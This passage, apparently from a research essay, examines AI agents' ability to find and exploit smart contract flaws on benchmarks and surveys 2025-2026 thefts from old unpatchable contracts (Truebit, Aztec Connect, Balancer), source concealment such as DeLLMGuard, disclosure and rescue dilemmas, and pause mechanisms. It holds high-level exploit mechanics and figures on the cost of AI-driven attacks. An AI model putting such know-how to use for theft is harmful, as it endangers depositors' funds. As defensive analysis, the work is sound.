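Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, found a much larger gap between detection and exploitation, in the opposite direction. They suspected that models had seen many of EVMbench's flaws in training, since about 36 of the 40 audits dated from before August 2025, so they collected 22 thefts that took place after mid-February 2026, when all the models they tested were already public. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases they could grade (65%). But when five agents each attempted all 22 thefts, with six hours per attempt, none of the 110 attempts made a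 profit. The agents mostly read code without settling on a plan, gave up after failed transactions, or could not put the necessary steps together.

These results are hard to reconcile with SCONE-bench, where Opus 4.5 exploited the contracts in 13 of the 20 recent thefts it attempted. Progress between models cannot explain the difference, because Opus 4.5 is older than Opus 4.6. Differences in set-up probably explain much of it. Xiao and colleagues gave each model eight attempts, a large starting balance and prepared information about the contract, while Peng and colleagues ran most of their tests once and left the agents to gather the funds and information they needed. The two groups also used different thefts. Peng and colleagues found that even changing the software that passes instructions to a model and carries out its commands shifted detection scores by up to five percentage points.

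A result of zero does not show that a model lacks the ability, since a determined attacker can try repeatedly and improve the set-up. Such a result can also go out of date quickly. Two months later, Mythos Preview succeeded 12 times out of 12.

Models have improved again since May. In its system card (safety report) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls them its strongest models for cybersecurity so far. Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all the tests Anthropic reported. The tests named in the summary, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, use flaws in ordinary software such as web browsers and the Linux operating system. The results suggest that newer models are also better at exploiting contracts, but the tests don't measure the cost per flaw.

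### What benchmarks of robbed contracts cannot show

A benchmark of robbed contracts contains only contracts with flaws, whereas in the search of 2,849 contracts the agents gained nothing from 2,847. False alarms do little harm to an attacker, because an agent can test each exploit on a private copy and discard the ones that fail. But a developer who asks for a written list of possible flaws has to check every item. EVMbench and the test by Peng and colleagues both count the real flaws an agent finds and ignore the false ones. Peng and colleagues point out that an agent that reports 20 flaws, only three of them real, may create more work than it saves. OpenAI also has no reliable way to tell whether an agent's extra findings are mistakes or flaws that human reviewers missed.

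Success on these benchmarks is weak evidence of how many flaws remain in contracts that nobody has robbed. People found every flaw in the collections, so flaws too subtle for people to find are missing. An agent that finds nothing in an ordinary contract may have missed a flaw, so the two new flaws found in the search are a minimum. *AI Smart Contract Audit* (Mansouri, November 2026) describes a test that does not depend on past thefts. The audit firm Dedaub hid eight of its own audit reports and ran AI agents on the same code, and the agents caught some of the flaws and missed others. But Dedaub sells audits, and the agents were still tested against flaws that its reviewers had found.

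Simulated thefts are also simpler than real ones. An agent working on a private copy has no rivals trying to take the same money. Nearly all thefts in CyberChainBench use a single transaction, so the collection provides little evidence about attacks that need several transactions over a longer period. EVMbench runs on an empty blockchain instead of a copy of a real one, and OpenAI warns that widely used contracts may be harder to exploit because they have had much more scrutiny.

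Xiao and colleagues searched only contracts less than about six months old, most of which had probably had little review. For unpatchable code, the largest gap in their search is that it left out contracts that have gone unchanged for years and hold large sums, where flaws may be rarer but each one is worth far more.

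## What has happened to old contracts that nobody can fix?

Thieves have been searching the older contracts that Xiao and colleagues left out. If unpatchable code favors attackers, flaws in it should surface years after release, and its owners should be unable to limit the damage. Thefts in 2026 from two systems, Truebit and Aztec Connect, test this prediction. Aztec Connect's makers could not stop the theft. Truebit's makers could have repaired the flaw at any time, but apparently never found it.

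### Truebit

Truebit lets people run large computations outside Ethereum and check the results on it. It launched in April 2021 with its own token, TRU. One of its contracts sold TRU for ether, Ethereum's currency, and bought it back at a lower price. On January 8, 2026, a thief took 8,535 ether from this contract. The ether was worth $26.44 million, according to The Record's *At least $26 million in crypto stolen from Truebit platform* (2026).

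The flaw was an integer overflow. A contract sets aside a fixed amount of space for each number, and a result too large for that space wraps around to a small one. Truebit's price formula checked for overflow everywhere except in one addition. An attacker could exploit that addition to get TRU for nothing and exchange it for the contract's ether. The attack cost less than $40, according to *The Truebit Exploit Explained* (2026) by the security firm Cantina.

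Reviewers of new contracts now check rigorously for overflow, a familiar kind of flaw, although Cetus, an exchange on another blockchain, still lost about $220 million to an overflow in 2025. Truebit's contract seems not to have had that scrutiny. DL News' *Truebit hit by $26m exploit as attackers increasingly target older DeFi protocols* found no public record of an outside audit, and the team had not published the contract's source code.

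The contract once held almost 44,000 ether, worth about $140 million, according to Protos' *Legacy DeFi platforms lose $27M as hacking spree continues into 2026* (2026). For nearly five years a thief could have taken a large sum with a simple exploit, and apparently nobody noticed. The lack of a theft in those years was therefore not evidence that attackers had searched the contract and failed.

Cantina also found that Truebit's contracts were upgradeable, so someone with the admin key could have replaced the faulty formula at any time since 2021. But being able to upgrade a contract adds little safety if nobody reviews it, because a team can patch only the flaws it knows about. Cantina describes years of missed opportunities to review the code again as compilers and Ethereum itself changed.

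Once the theft was public, others copied it, and a second thief took roughly $250,000. Truebit made its first statement about two hours after the alarm, warning people to stay away from the contract. By then the price of the TRU token had fallen from 16 cents to almost nothing, so its holders lost money too. These details come from *Truebit* (2026), published by Rekt, a site for anonymous reports of cryptocurrency thefts. The report also cites the security firm PeckShield's finding that the main thief's wallet had taken about 5 ether from another project, Sparkle, twelve days earlier.

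### Aztec Connect

Aztec Connect let people use Ethereum's financial services privately. It was a rollup, a system that gathers many users' transactions into a batch and settles the batch on Ethereum with a single proof that they are all valid. The proof was zero-knowledge, meaning it revealed nothing else about the transactions. Aztec Labs, the company behind it, ran the computer that assembled the batches.

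In March 2023, eight months after the launch, Aztec announced that it could not support both Aztec Connect and the new network it was building. Under the schedule in its *A giant leap toward a fully programmable encrypted zkRollup* (2023), deposits would stop at the end of that month, and users would have a year to withdraw for free. After March 31, 2024, withdrawals would become "highly technical", because users would have to run the batching software themselves or rely on volunteers.

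Some users missed the deadline. One had deposited ether in Aztec Connect from two wallets in late 2022 and had assumed that it was safe to leave the money there. The user asked for help on Aztec's forum in a post titled *(I wasn't paying attention) ETH still on Aztec Connect*.

In April 2024, just after installing a final upgrade, Aztec Labs gave up all its administrative powers over the contracts so that users could keep withdrawing without the company. The security firm BlockSec noted that no outside auditor had reviewed the upgrade, according to The Defiant. It is unclear whether the upgrade introduced the flaw or the flaw was already there, but either way, the last change before a freeze needs the most careful review.

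One part of the system checked the proof for each batch and another moved the money, but the two could use different sets of transactions for the same batch. As a result, the contract could credit someone with a deposit that nobody had made. On June 14, 2026, a thief used this flaw to withdraw about $2.19 million.

The security firm Blockaid flagged the thief's preparations six minutes before the theft, and Aztec Labs identified the theft four minutes afterward. But nobody could act on the warning, as Blockaid's *$2.19M Drained on Aztec* (2026) acknowledges. The firm, which sells this kind of monitoring, argues that six minutes would be enough to stop a theft from a system that someone still controls.

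The next morning, after the first theft had become public, somebody using a different wallet exploited the same flaw to take about $88,000 that the first thief had left behind.

In 2023, Aztec Labs paid a $450,000 bounty for a report of an earlier critical flaw in the same code and fixed the flaw with the admin keys it still held, according to Rekt's *Aztec Connect*. The keys might not have helped if a thief had found that flaw before the honest researcher who reported it, as a thief did with the 2026 flaw. By 2026, Aztec Labs no longer had the keys, so even an honest report could not have led to a fix.

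### The second Aztec theft

On June 17, three days after the first theft, a thief took money from another of Aztec's retired products, a private payments system from 2021. PeckShield estimated the loss at $2.165 million, according to The Block's *Aztec investigates $2 million exploit of deprecated payments product*. Aztec Labs had no control over this contract either.

The flaw was in an emergency exit, a function that let users withdraw their money if Aztec's computers stopped working. It could accept proof that someone owned funds that never existed. Rekt's *Aztec Bridge* describes how Aztec's developers had removed this component from their source code years earlier, but the contract on the blockchain still accepted proofs made with it. A reviewer who read only the current source code would not have seen the problem.

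Rekt also reports that the audit firm TrustSec asked what a white hat, a researcher who looks for flaws in order to report them or rescue the money, should do after finding a flaw in a project that nobody controls. Publishing the flaw alerts thieves. Rescuing the money means using the exploit, which brings legal risk, and automated traders may copy the transaction and take the money first. Keeping quiet leaves the money for the next person who finds the flaw. Depositors in Liquity V2 could move their funds when the team warned them. A community member quoted by Rekt thought many of Aztec's remaining depositors had probably lost access to their wallets or forgotten about the money. If so, a warning might not have reached them.

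### Other attacks on old projects

The Aztec and Truebit thefts are part of a longer series of thefts from old projects. In November 2025, Balancer lost $128 million from a contract that had passed several audits. In December, contracts from Ribbon Finance, Rari Capital and Yearn, all well known in the cryptocurrency boom of 2020 to 2022, also lost money. In June 2026, shortly before the Aztec thefts, attackers took $1.34 million from retired trading pools on Raydium and $7.3 million from old contracts made by DxSale.

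Some of these thefts don't support the case against unpatchable code. The table covers attacks from October 2025 to January 2026, with the amounts and causes that Rekt and Protos reported.

| Project | Date | Loss | How the attacker got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abracadabra | October 2025 | $1.8 million | Retired contracts that were still running |
| Yearn (yETH) | November 2025 | $9 million | Flaw in a neglected pool that let it issue unlimited tokens |
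| Ribbon Finance | December 2025 | $2.7 million | Weakness in the controls over a proxy |
| Rari Capital | December 2025 | About $2 million | Takeover of the account that controlled the project |
| Futureswap | December 2025 | At least $550,000 | Vote won with borrowed tokens |
| Futureswap | January 2026 | Just over $400,000 | Contract with unpublished source code |

In the December thefts from Ribbon, Rari and Futureswap, the attackers targeted control of the projects, which they could not have seized if nobody had held it. These thefts are evidence about neglect, and we can learn little from them about the danger of code that cannot be patched.

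### Counting thefts by the age of the contract

The best evidence on the age of exploited contracts comes from CertiK, a security firm that audits contracts and tracks thefts. CertiK (2026) counted 204 thefts that exploited code flaws in the first half of 2026, and 73 of them were from contracts at least a year old. In all of 2025, it counted 45 thefts from contracts that old, out of 240 that exploited code flaws, according to CertiK's *2025 Skynet Hack3D Web3安全报告*.

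Halving the 2025 figures gives a rough comparison between periods of equal length:

| Thefts through code flaws | Average half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts at least a year old | 22.5 | 73 | +224% |
| Newer contracts | 97.5 | 131 | +34% |
| All contracts | 120 | 204 | +70% |

Thefts from older contracts more than tripled, while thefts from newer ones rose by about a third. CertiK suggests that attackers are "systematically revisiting legacy codebases".

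Owners can still patch many year-old contracts, so CertiK's count of 73 does not show how many were beyond repair. In the CyberChainBench collection of robbed contracts, 72% had no proxy, which suggests that a large share of CertiK's 73 were unpatchable too. The number of old contracts also grows every year, because a contract normally stays on the blockchain after its users leave, so thefts from old contracts would increase somewhat even if each contract were as safe as before. But the number of old contracts worth robbing is unlikely to have tripled in a year, so growth alone probably cannot explain the change.

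The sums are small compared with other kinds of theft. Code flaws accounted for 59% of the incidents that CertiK counted in the first half of 2026 but only about 12% of the losses, or $151.6 million of $1.32 billion. Most of the rest came from stolen keys and phishing, in which thieves trick people into handing over access.

### Why the totals differ

Other trackers give quite different totals for the same six months. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) is the source of the figures for Immunefi, which runs bug bounty programs, and for the audit firm QuillAudits.

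| Tracker | Incidents | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| CertiK | 344 | $1.32 billion |
| Sypalo and Syrotin | 224 | $1.32 billion |
| Immunefi | 207 | $972 million |
| QuillAudits | 87 | $935 million |

Much of the gap in losses probably comes from differences in what each tracker counts. CertiK includes 63 phishing cases totaling $366 million in losses. Without them, its total is $949 million, close to the Immunefi and QuillAudits totals. QuillAudits counts only decentralized finance (DeFi), the lending, trading and other financial services that run on smart contracts.

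A tracker that leaves out small thefts would report far fewer incidents but almost the same total losses. Half of CertiK's incidents involved less than about $139,000, and two thefts, from KelpDAO and Drift, made up nearly 44% of the losses it recorded.

Including phishing also affects the trend. According to The Block, Blockaid verified more incidents in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. CertiK counted 344 incidents in the first half of 2026, almost the same as the 345 it counted a year earlier. But its phishing cases fell from 132 to 63, so its other incidents rose 32%, from 213 to 281. Both firms therefore found more attacks of the kind that matters for contracts.

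Trackers may also subtract money that was frozen or returned. CertiK put losses in October 2026 at about $6.5 billion, or $3.47 billion after subtracting the $3.03 billion that authorities or companies froze or returned, according to 品傳媒's *CertiK：2026年加密貨幣駭損達92億美元創紀錄 10月單月65億美元* (2026). Most of the October loss came from a theft on October 29 from online wallets of Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. October's losses brought CertiK's total for the year to a record of about $9.2 billion.

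Losses in November were much lower. CertiK counted $268.2 million, of which $207.6 million came from wallet breaches (Rivas, 2026, *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November*). PeckShield counted $268.8 million from 64 major hacks (CoinLab, 2026, *PeckShield*). CertiK's total leaves at most about $61 million for code flaws, phishing and everything else. The published autumn totals do not separate thefts by contract age, so they cannot show whether the rise in attacks on old code continued.

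### Is there a wave of AI hacks?

In May 2026 the founder of OpenZeppelin called all of DeFi unsafe. Haseeb Qureshi of Dragonfly, which invests in cryptocurrency companies, called the fear a false alarm, citing lower monthly losses and a smaller median hack. CertiK says it is hard to prove that attackers used AI. All three firms have a commercial interest in this debate, since OpenZeppelin and CertiK sell audits and Dragonfly's investments depend on confidence in the industry.

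Qureshi has a good case on the sums stolen. Immunefi found that DeFi losses in 2026 were 74% below their 2022 peak, even though it counted a record number of incidents for a six-month period. If AI had made the largest contracts easy to rob, losses from code flaws should have been far higher than $151.6 million in half a year.

Monthly totals are a poor guide to contract flaws, however, because they mostly reflect a few large thefts of other kinds. CertiK's figures imply losses of about $1.4 billion from July to September, more than in the first half of the year, and the Binance theft followed. Those months weaken the argument based on lower losses, but they don't show that contracts became less safe, since thieves reached Binance's money through its wallets.

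The falling median fits either view. The typical theft would shrink if large contracts became safer, but also if cheaper searching made small contracts worth robbing, as Gervais and Zhou's calculation predicts. Suppose thieves rob three contracts of $1 million each in one month, then three more of that size and five of $50,000 each in the next. The median falls from $1 million to $50,000, although thefts and losses have both gone up. Immunefi reported more incidents and lower losses, as one would expect if thieves were taking smaller sums from more places.

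The rise in thefts from old contracts fits the timing of better AI models, but there are other possible explanations. DL News notes that developers wrote many of these contracts when fewer people knew about flaws that are now familiar, so someone with today's knowledge can find mistakes that an auditor missed in 2020. Conventional tools for testing contracts and translating bytecode into readable form are also more widely available. Newer contracts may have become harder to rob, which would push thieves towards older ones. A few specialists could account for many of the thefts, as PeckShield's link between Truebit and Sparkle suggests.

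Blockchain records can't show whether AI found the flaws in Truebit or Aztec Connect, because they show what an exploit did and not how its author found the flaw. Better evidence would have to come from a thief's computer or an AI company's records. Cantina and Blockaid both argue that AI has made it cheaper to search old code. The benchmark results support them on what is possible, but don't show that AI found the flaws in these two cases, and a skilled person could have found Truebit's without it.

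Whether the thefts continue depends on what caused them to rise. If thieves are mostly working through old contracts with familiar kinds of flaw, there should be fewer left to rob as thieves empty them or users withdraw their funds. If better AI models caused the rise in thefts, each new generation could expose flaws that earlier searches missed, and contracts that survived 2026 would still be at risk.

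## Does it help to keep the code, or a flaw in it, secret?

Owners who cannot patch a contract can still try to hide its flaws from attackers. They can withhold the source code, which makes flaws harder to find, or hope that anyone who finds a flaw will keep quiet about it. Either kind of secrecy can also shut out people who would have helped.

### What publishing the source code does

A contract's bytecode is always public, so a project can keep only its source code secret. Source code is called "verified" once a website has matched it to the bytecode, but this check does not test for flaws.

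Projects publish their source code to win depositors' trust and to let outsiders review it. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input*, argue that this used to be fairly safe because both sides relied on human experts to read code, and a project could justify spending more expert time on its own contract than a thief could on any one target. AI agents weaken this protection because they can read thousands of contracts for about a dollar each.

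Many developers never publish their source code. Xiao and colleagues counted 39,000 newly deployed tokens on Binance Smart Chain that people had traded in September 2025. About 15,500 of them (40%) had no published source, and their search for new flaws skipped these tokens.

White hats have the same tools for reading bytecode as thieves, but less reason to use them. According to BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says*, several projects that lost money through unpublished contracts had excluded those contracts from their bug bounties. A researcher who found a flaw in one could therefore expect no reward for reporting it, while a thief could take everything in the contract.

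### Thefts from contracts with unpublished source

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, reported in June 2026 that thieves had taken at least $36.7 million in six months from contracts with unpublished source code. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors* (2026) lists the losses: $26.2 million from Truebit, $5.9 million from Trusted Volumes, $3.2 million from Aperture Finance and $1.4 million from Ekubo. The last three contracts failed to check properly who was calling them or what the caller had sent. These are familiar mistakes that a reviewer with the source code would have had a good chance of catching.

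Chainalysis blames better tools for the thefts. Programs called decompilers turn bytecode back into something close to source code, and a language model can then look for common errors and rank contracts by how much a thief could take. A specialist once needed days to do this for one contract, but these tools can now do it for much of a blockchain. Thieves could have found the four flaws this way, but that is not evidence that they did.

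The four thefts made up less than 4% of the more than $1 billion lost across decentralized finance in the same six months, most of which came from contracts with published source. This does not show that unpublished contracts are safer, since most large projects publish their code and hold most of the money. A fair comparison would need the amount of money held in each kind of contract, which neither account of the study gives.

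Public code can also be hard to understand. zkSecurity, an audit firm, argues in *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* that zero-knowledge systems, which rely on advanced cryptography, used to have an "accidental shelter" because so few attackers could follow them. In 2026 the firm saw the first two known exploits of such systems in live use. Both systems had the same mistake in their initial set-up, which an AI model detects at once when given a very simple request. White hats used one exploit to rescue about $1.5 million, and somebody used the other to drain 5 ether. zkSecurity sells audits and an AI auditing tool, so it gains from this argument, but the two cases suggest that being hard to understand no longer protects code much on its own.

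### Publishing the code but separating it from the contract

Huang, Ji and colleagues designed DeLLMGuard to make automated searches harder while keeping the benefits of publication. It leaves the source code public but separates it from the address where the contract runs. A searcher who starts from that address has to work out how several contracts fit together to find the right code. The system also checks that the contract's own code still runs unchanged.

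The test of DeLLMGuard used 387 contracts from SCONE-bench that thieves had already robbed. Three AI agents each had one attempt of up to 45 minutes per contract and had to explain the flaw without writing an exploit. Another AI model compared each explanation with the known cause, and its judgments agreed well with people's on a sample of 194. DeLLMGuard reduced the share of fully correct diagnoses from 23.5% to 6.6%, and the share that were at least partly correct from 42.3% to 13.4%.

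The table gives the number of correct diagnoses for the 341 contracts that did not use a proxy. The "hidden source" column gives the results when the agents had only the bytecode. For the last column, the researchers told the agents how the defense works.

| Model | Published source | Hidden source | DeLLMGuard | DeLLMGuard, agent informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 109 | 46 | 44 | 35 |
| GPT 5.5 | 96 | 31 | 12 | 32 |
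| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49 | 25 | 11 | Not tested |

Hiding the source still hinders AI agents. It cut correct diagnoses by half to two thirds. Unpublished code can be read, as Chainalysis says, but it is harder to read. DeLLMGuard worked about as well as hiding the source against GLM 5.2 and better against the other two models. Once GPT 5.5 knew about the defense, its score rose from 12 to 32, almost the same as with hidden source. Real attackers would know too, because the design is public. For the remaining 46 contracts, which used proxies, the differences were too small to be statistically significant.

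### How long the gain might last, and who else pays for it

The published totals imply that DeLLMGuard raised an attacker's cost per correct diagnosis roughly ninefold for GPT 5.5 and more than fivefold for the other two models. GPT 5.5 spent $42.64 on the 341 contracts with published source, or about 44 cents per correct diagnosis. With DeLLMGuard, it spent $49.46 and got only 12 right, or about $4.12 each.

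By Gervais and Zhou's calculation, a ninefold rise would increase the amount a contract must hold for a thief to break even from $6,000 to $54,000, and for a bounty hunter from $60,000 to $540,000. A contract holding $20,000 would be better off, because thieves would no longer find it worth searching, but one holding $200,000 would be worse off, because it would still attract thieves and no longer attract the bounty hunters who might have reported its flaws.

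Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a project's hired auditors can get a full list of how its contracts connect, while independent researchers have to reconstruct those connections themselves. A project could give bounty hunters the same list, but thieves can sign up as bounty hunters.

The gain also depends on a current weakness of AI agents. In the test, the agents usually found the next contract in the chain but then failed to recover its code or to understand what they had recovered, even though all the information they needed was on the blockchain. Huang and colleagues expect that better agents may reduce the effect, and Opus 4.8 is no longer Anthropic's strongest model for this kind of work. An attacker can also run an agent many times, whereas each agent in the test had one attempt per contract.

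For a contract that its owners can upgrade, a few months' delay may be worthwhile, because reviewers can use the time to find and fix flaws. For an unpatchable contract, the delay only postpones the theft unless depositors leave in the meantime. Developers also have to build DeLLMGuard in when they deploy, so it cannot protect the old contracts that thieves are now searching. If a contract has no flaw, a searcher will find nothing with or without DeLLMGuard, so reviewing code before release does more lasting good than concealing it.

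### Reporting a flaw that nobody can patch

Whoever finds a flaw must also decide how long to keep it secret. In the usual patch cycle, called coordinated disclosure, the finder stays silent while the vendor prepares a patch. Many finders set a deadline so that a slow vendor cannot keep users uninformed indefinitely. Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws, publishes the details 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not a patch exists, and will cut this to 30 days in 2028, according to *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (Zorz, 2026).

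A disclosure deadline pressures a vendor to fix a flaw, so it achieves nothing when nobody can patch the code. The finder then faces the dilemma TrustSec raised after the Aztec thefts, in which neither publishing the flaw nor keeping quiet protects the money.

Xiao and colleagues faced this problem with the two new flaws their agents found in October 2025. One was in a token contract, where a function meant only to estimate rewards could credit the caller with extra tokens. The exploit was worth about $2,500 at the time and would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was available for trading. The researchers wrote to the developers using contact details left in the source code. When nobody replied, they turned to the Security Alliance (SEAL), a nonprofit that helps projects respond to attacks. While they and SEAL were planning a rescue, an anonymous white hat recovered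 all the money at risk and returned it to its owners.

The other flaw was in a service for launching new tokens. The contract did not check who was entitled to collect certain trading fees, so anyone could claim them. The researchers found no way to contact the developer. Four days after the agents found the flaw, a thief found it independently and took about $1,000 in fees.

Two small cases can't show how often rescuers win such races. No developer responded in either case, which Xiao and colleagues describe as a common problem because blockchain users are often anonymous. In both cases somebody else exploited the flaw soon after the AI agents found it, so keeping it secret would have protected the money only briefly.

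Researchers may also be losing places to report flaws. AI tools have flooded bug bounty programs with duplicates and worthless submissions, and zkSecurity says that closing a program for this reason is becoming normal. It argues that projects should instead sort reports faster and make bad ones costlier to submit, because closing a program also turns away reports of real flaws.

### Rescuing the money first

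If nobody can repair a contract, a white hat may be able to move the money out before a thief does. On a public blockchain the rescue looks like a theft, because both use the flaw to take other people's money. They differ only in what happens to the money afterwards.

In August 2022 people using more than 300 addresses drained over $186 million from Nomad, a bridge for moving funds between blockchains. Some of them were trying to protect the money. Security Alliance's *Crypto ❤️ Security Researchers* (2024) recounts how people who later founded the group helped Nomad recover $38.8 million, about a fifth of the total, from several of these rescuers. Anyone trying to protect the money had to take it first and hope that Nomad, and perhaps a court, would believe that they meant to return it.

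The law gives these rescuers little protection, since most anti-hacking laws are older than the idea of hacking for good, according to disclose.io's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards & Tools*. In February 2024 a group of researchers and lawyers, including Pettigrove and Bacina, proposed that projects give white hats permission in advance. The resulting agreement, Security Alliance's *Public SEAL Whitehat Safe Harbor Agreement*, allows white hats to intervene only during an "active exploit" and requires them to return the money to an address that the project has chosen.

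Security Alliance's *key terms* defines an active exploit as one that has begun and remains a threat, or one that is highly likely to begin imminently. A project adopts the safe harbor agreement by recording its terms in a public contract on the blockchain, including the rescuers' reward, any identity checks and an emergency contact. A company or a group governed by token votes can do this, in under an hour according to Security Alliance's *safe harbor* guide. In *Adopt The SEAL Safe Harbor Agreement*, samczsun, dickson and Alexu proposed that the Ethereum Name Service, which gives blockchain addresses readable names, adopt the agreement, arguing that ordinary procedures are too slow during an attack.

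Security Alliance's *Safe Harbor for Whitehats* does not protect white hats who exploit a project that nobody is attacking. It warns that they may be liable and tells them to report the flaw instead: "If you have time to read this, you have time to responsibly disclose." The Security Alliance also makes clear that white hats remain responsible for obeying the law under the agreement, and a private contract cannot bind a prosecutor.

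This rule makes sense when a project can patch. Without it, anyone could take a project's money, call it a rescue and claim a reward, even when a private report would have been enough. But for an unpatchable contract, a report may do no good, and the best time for a rescue is before any thief knows about the flaw. The agreement doesn't protect a white hat who acts that early, unless they can argue that an attack is imminent. That argument is getting stronger as searches get cheaper, but it is uncertain how a court would treat it.

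The agreement helps more after a theft has happened. After the first Aztec Connect theft, for example, the flaw could still be exploited, so a white hat covered by such an agreement could have moved the remaining $88,000 before somebody else took it.

Someone still has to adopt the agreement for the project and receive the money. The developers in Xiao and colleagues' two cases, who had vanished or could not be traced, would probably never have done so. Teams that plan to give up control of a contract can adopt the agreement before they leave and name a recovery address that someone will still be watching years later, though that means trusting whoever holds its key.

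### A flaw that active developers could fix

Zcash had a more dangerous flaw than either of those contracts did, and its developers closed it in about four days. Zcash is a cryptocurrency that lets users hide their transactions, and Orchard is the newest of the shielded pools that hold the hidden funds. In April 2026 Shielded Labs, a group that supports Zcash, hired the security researcher Taylor Hornby to look for flaws. He reviewed Orchard with Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released on May 28, and on May 29 he found that the pool could accept false transactions.

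Hornby wrote a working exploit with the model's help and tested it on a private network, where it created unlimited, undetectable counterfeit coins. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026) say in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* that the flaw had been there since Orchard opened in May 2022, despite years of study by leading cryptographers.

According to the developers' account, *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*, Hornby reported the flaw privately to the Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL) just before midnight on May 29. Its engineers confirmed the flaw within hours and had a plan the next day. On May 31 they began contacting exchanges and miners, who run the computers that add transactions to the ledger.

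The fix changed the rules that every computer on the network applies. ZODL could write the new software, but miners, exchanges and others had to choose to run it. A direct patch would have revealed too much about the flaw to anyone who read the new code, so the developers first released an update that stopped all Orchard transactions without showing why, and then released the fix.

The first attempt to stop the pool failed, and a second update took effect late on June 1, about two hours later than planned. The network was unstable for some hours while miners switched over. Orchard reopened just after midnight on June 3, after being suspended for about 24 hours. Users on the project's forum complained that some wallets and websites were still following the old version of the ledger. ZODL shared information about the flaw with other projects that had copied Orchard's technology.

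Fixing the flaw could not show whether anyone had used it in the previous four years. The developers found no evidence that anyone had, and Zcash protects its total supply by letting no more coins leave a pool than went in. Counterfeit coins inside the Orchard pool could still have come at the expense of honest holders. Wilcox and colleagues think this unlikely, but say that cryptography alone cannot rule it out because Orchard hides its transactions. They have proposed moving all Orchard coins to a new pool and counting them on the way.

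When Shielded Labs disclosed the flaw on June 4, the price of Zcash's currency, ZEC, fell 31%, according to The Block's *Security researcher finds Zcash vulnerability allowing 'unlimited' counterfeit minting; ZEC drops 31%* (2026). A project therefore has a financial reason to keep quiet about a flaw even after fixing it. Wilcox and colleagues published anyway, arguing that users should not have to rely on the developers' judgment that the coins were sound.

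Zcash needed to keep its flaw secret only for the four days between Hornby's report and the fix. Someone who found the Aztec Connect flaw after April 2024 would have had to keep it secret until every depositor had withdrawn, and some depositors may have lost the ability to withdraw.

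## Can a pause or a limit on losses stand in for a patch?

The Zcash developers stopped the Orchard pool before they repaired it. The owners of an unpatchable contract can't repair it, but they may be able to stop it if its developers built in a pause switch before release. Developers can also include rules that limit how much a thief can take, and these rules work even when nobody is watching.

### How a pause works

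A pausable contract stores a single yes-or-no value that records whether it is paused. In the usual design, which OpenZeppelin's *Pausable* describes, someone with the authority changes the value, and guarded functions then reject every call until someone changes it back. Before release, the developers choose which functions are guarded and who may change the value.

Balancer is an exchange that runs on Ethereum and several other blockchains. People deposit currencies in its pools, and traders pay a fee to swap one currency for another. In version 2, which opened in 2021, the developers let a multisig, a wallet that acts only when several of its holders sign, pause the pools. According to Balancer's *Emergency Pause*, the developers worried that the holders might not coordinate quickly enough in an emergency, so they gave the same power to a second address, controlled by a handful of people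 in different time zones. A pause stopped trading and new deposits. Depositors could still withdraw, and whoever triggered the pause gained no access to the deposits.

Even a handful of people may take too long to notice an attack. In early 2025 the security company Hypernative (2025) asked for the power to pause some of Balancer's pools automatically. Its software scans blockchains for signs of an attack, such as a new contract built to target Balancer, and uses a machine-learning model to identify the serious ones. Balancer's emergency multisig would install a module, a small contract that could pause pools with the signers' advance approval and do nothing else. In a rehearsal on a test network, the software detected a staged attack and paused every pool on its list without human help. Balancer agreed to the proposal.

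### Why the power to pause may expire

If the power to pause expires, users have to trust whoever holds it only while the code is new. The core of Balancer v2 had a three-month pause window, after which the system, in Balancer's words, "becomes unstoppable". Other v2 pools had a six-month window.

In August 2023 a white hat reported a rounding error that put about $200 million at risk, a fifth of all the money in Balancer, according to Immunefi's *Balancer Rounding Error Bugfix Review*. Balancer published a warning, and depositors withdrew most of the money within 48 hours. Thieves still took about $2.1 million, roughly 1% of the money at risk. They took it from pools that Balancer could not pause, as The Block's *Balancer confirms exploit after previous warning of a vulnerability* (2023) reported. The warning worked well because Balancer heard about the flaw before any thief used it.

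Balancer's members concluded in *Payload PR*, a 2024 proposal, that a pause would have prevented all of those losses. They introduced version 6 of the composable stable pools, which hold currencies of similar value, and allowed these pools to be paused during the four years from February 2024. A pause near the end of that period would last about six months at most, and the pool would then reopen permanently even if nobody acted.

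Any expiry date for the power to pause is a guess about how long flaws take to surface. Many flaws in OpenBSD took years, and the error that thieves exploited in Balancer in 2025 entered its code between July and September 2021. Even a four-year pause window that opened in September 2021 would have closed about six weeks before the theft.

At Lido, a service that pools its users' ether to help run Ethereum in return for rewards, whoever holds the power to pause must renew it, initially once a year, or it lapses. The power therefore doesn't run out while someone is still looking after the contract. Each pause also has a fixed length, initially 21 days, which allows about ten days for two successive votes, four for a compulsory delay before a decision takes effect, and seven for analysis.

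### The Balancer theft of November 2025

Balancer v2 converted amounts to a common scale before it calculated a trade, and it always rounded the result down. Rounding is safe when any error favors the pool, but here it sometimes favored the trader. A note in the code said the effect was "expected to be minimal", and it was in ordinary trades, but on November 3, 2025, a thief created conditions in which it was not. The v5 and v6 composable stable pools had the same error, and the main difference between them that day was that the v5 pools' pause window had closed. Balancer's deployment records date the v5 factory, the contract that creates the pools, to July 2023, so its six-month window had ended around January 2024.

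Rekt's *Balancer* (2025) gives the fullest timeline:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:46 | Hypernative's software flags abnormal trades |
| About 08:06 | Its emergency controls fire on every affected network |
| About 08:07 | The last v6 pool that Balancer can pause is frozen |
| About 08:15 | PeckShield publicly asks Balancer to look at the trades |
| 08:39 | First copycat theft |
| About 09:45 | Berachain's operators halt their whole blockchain |
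| After 15:45 | Balancer publicly confirms the theft |

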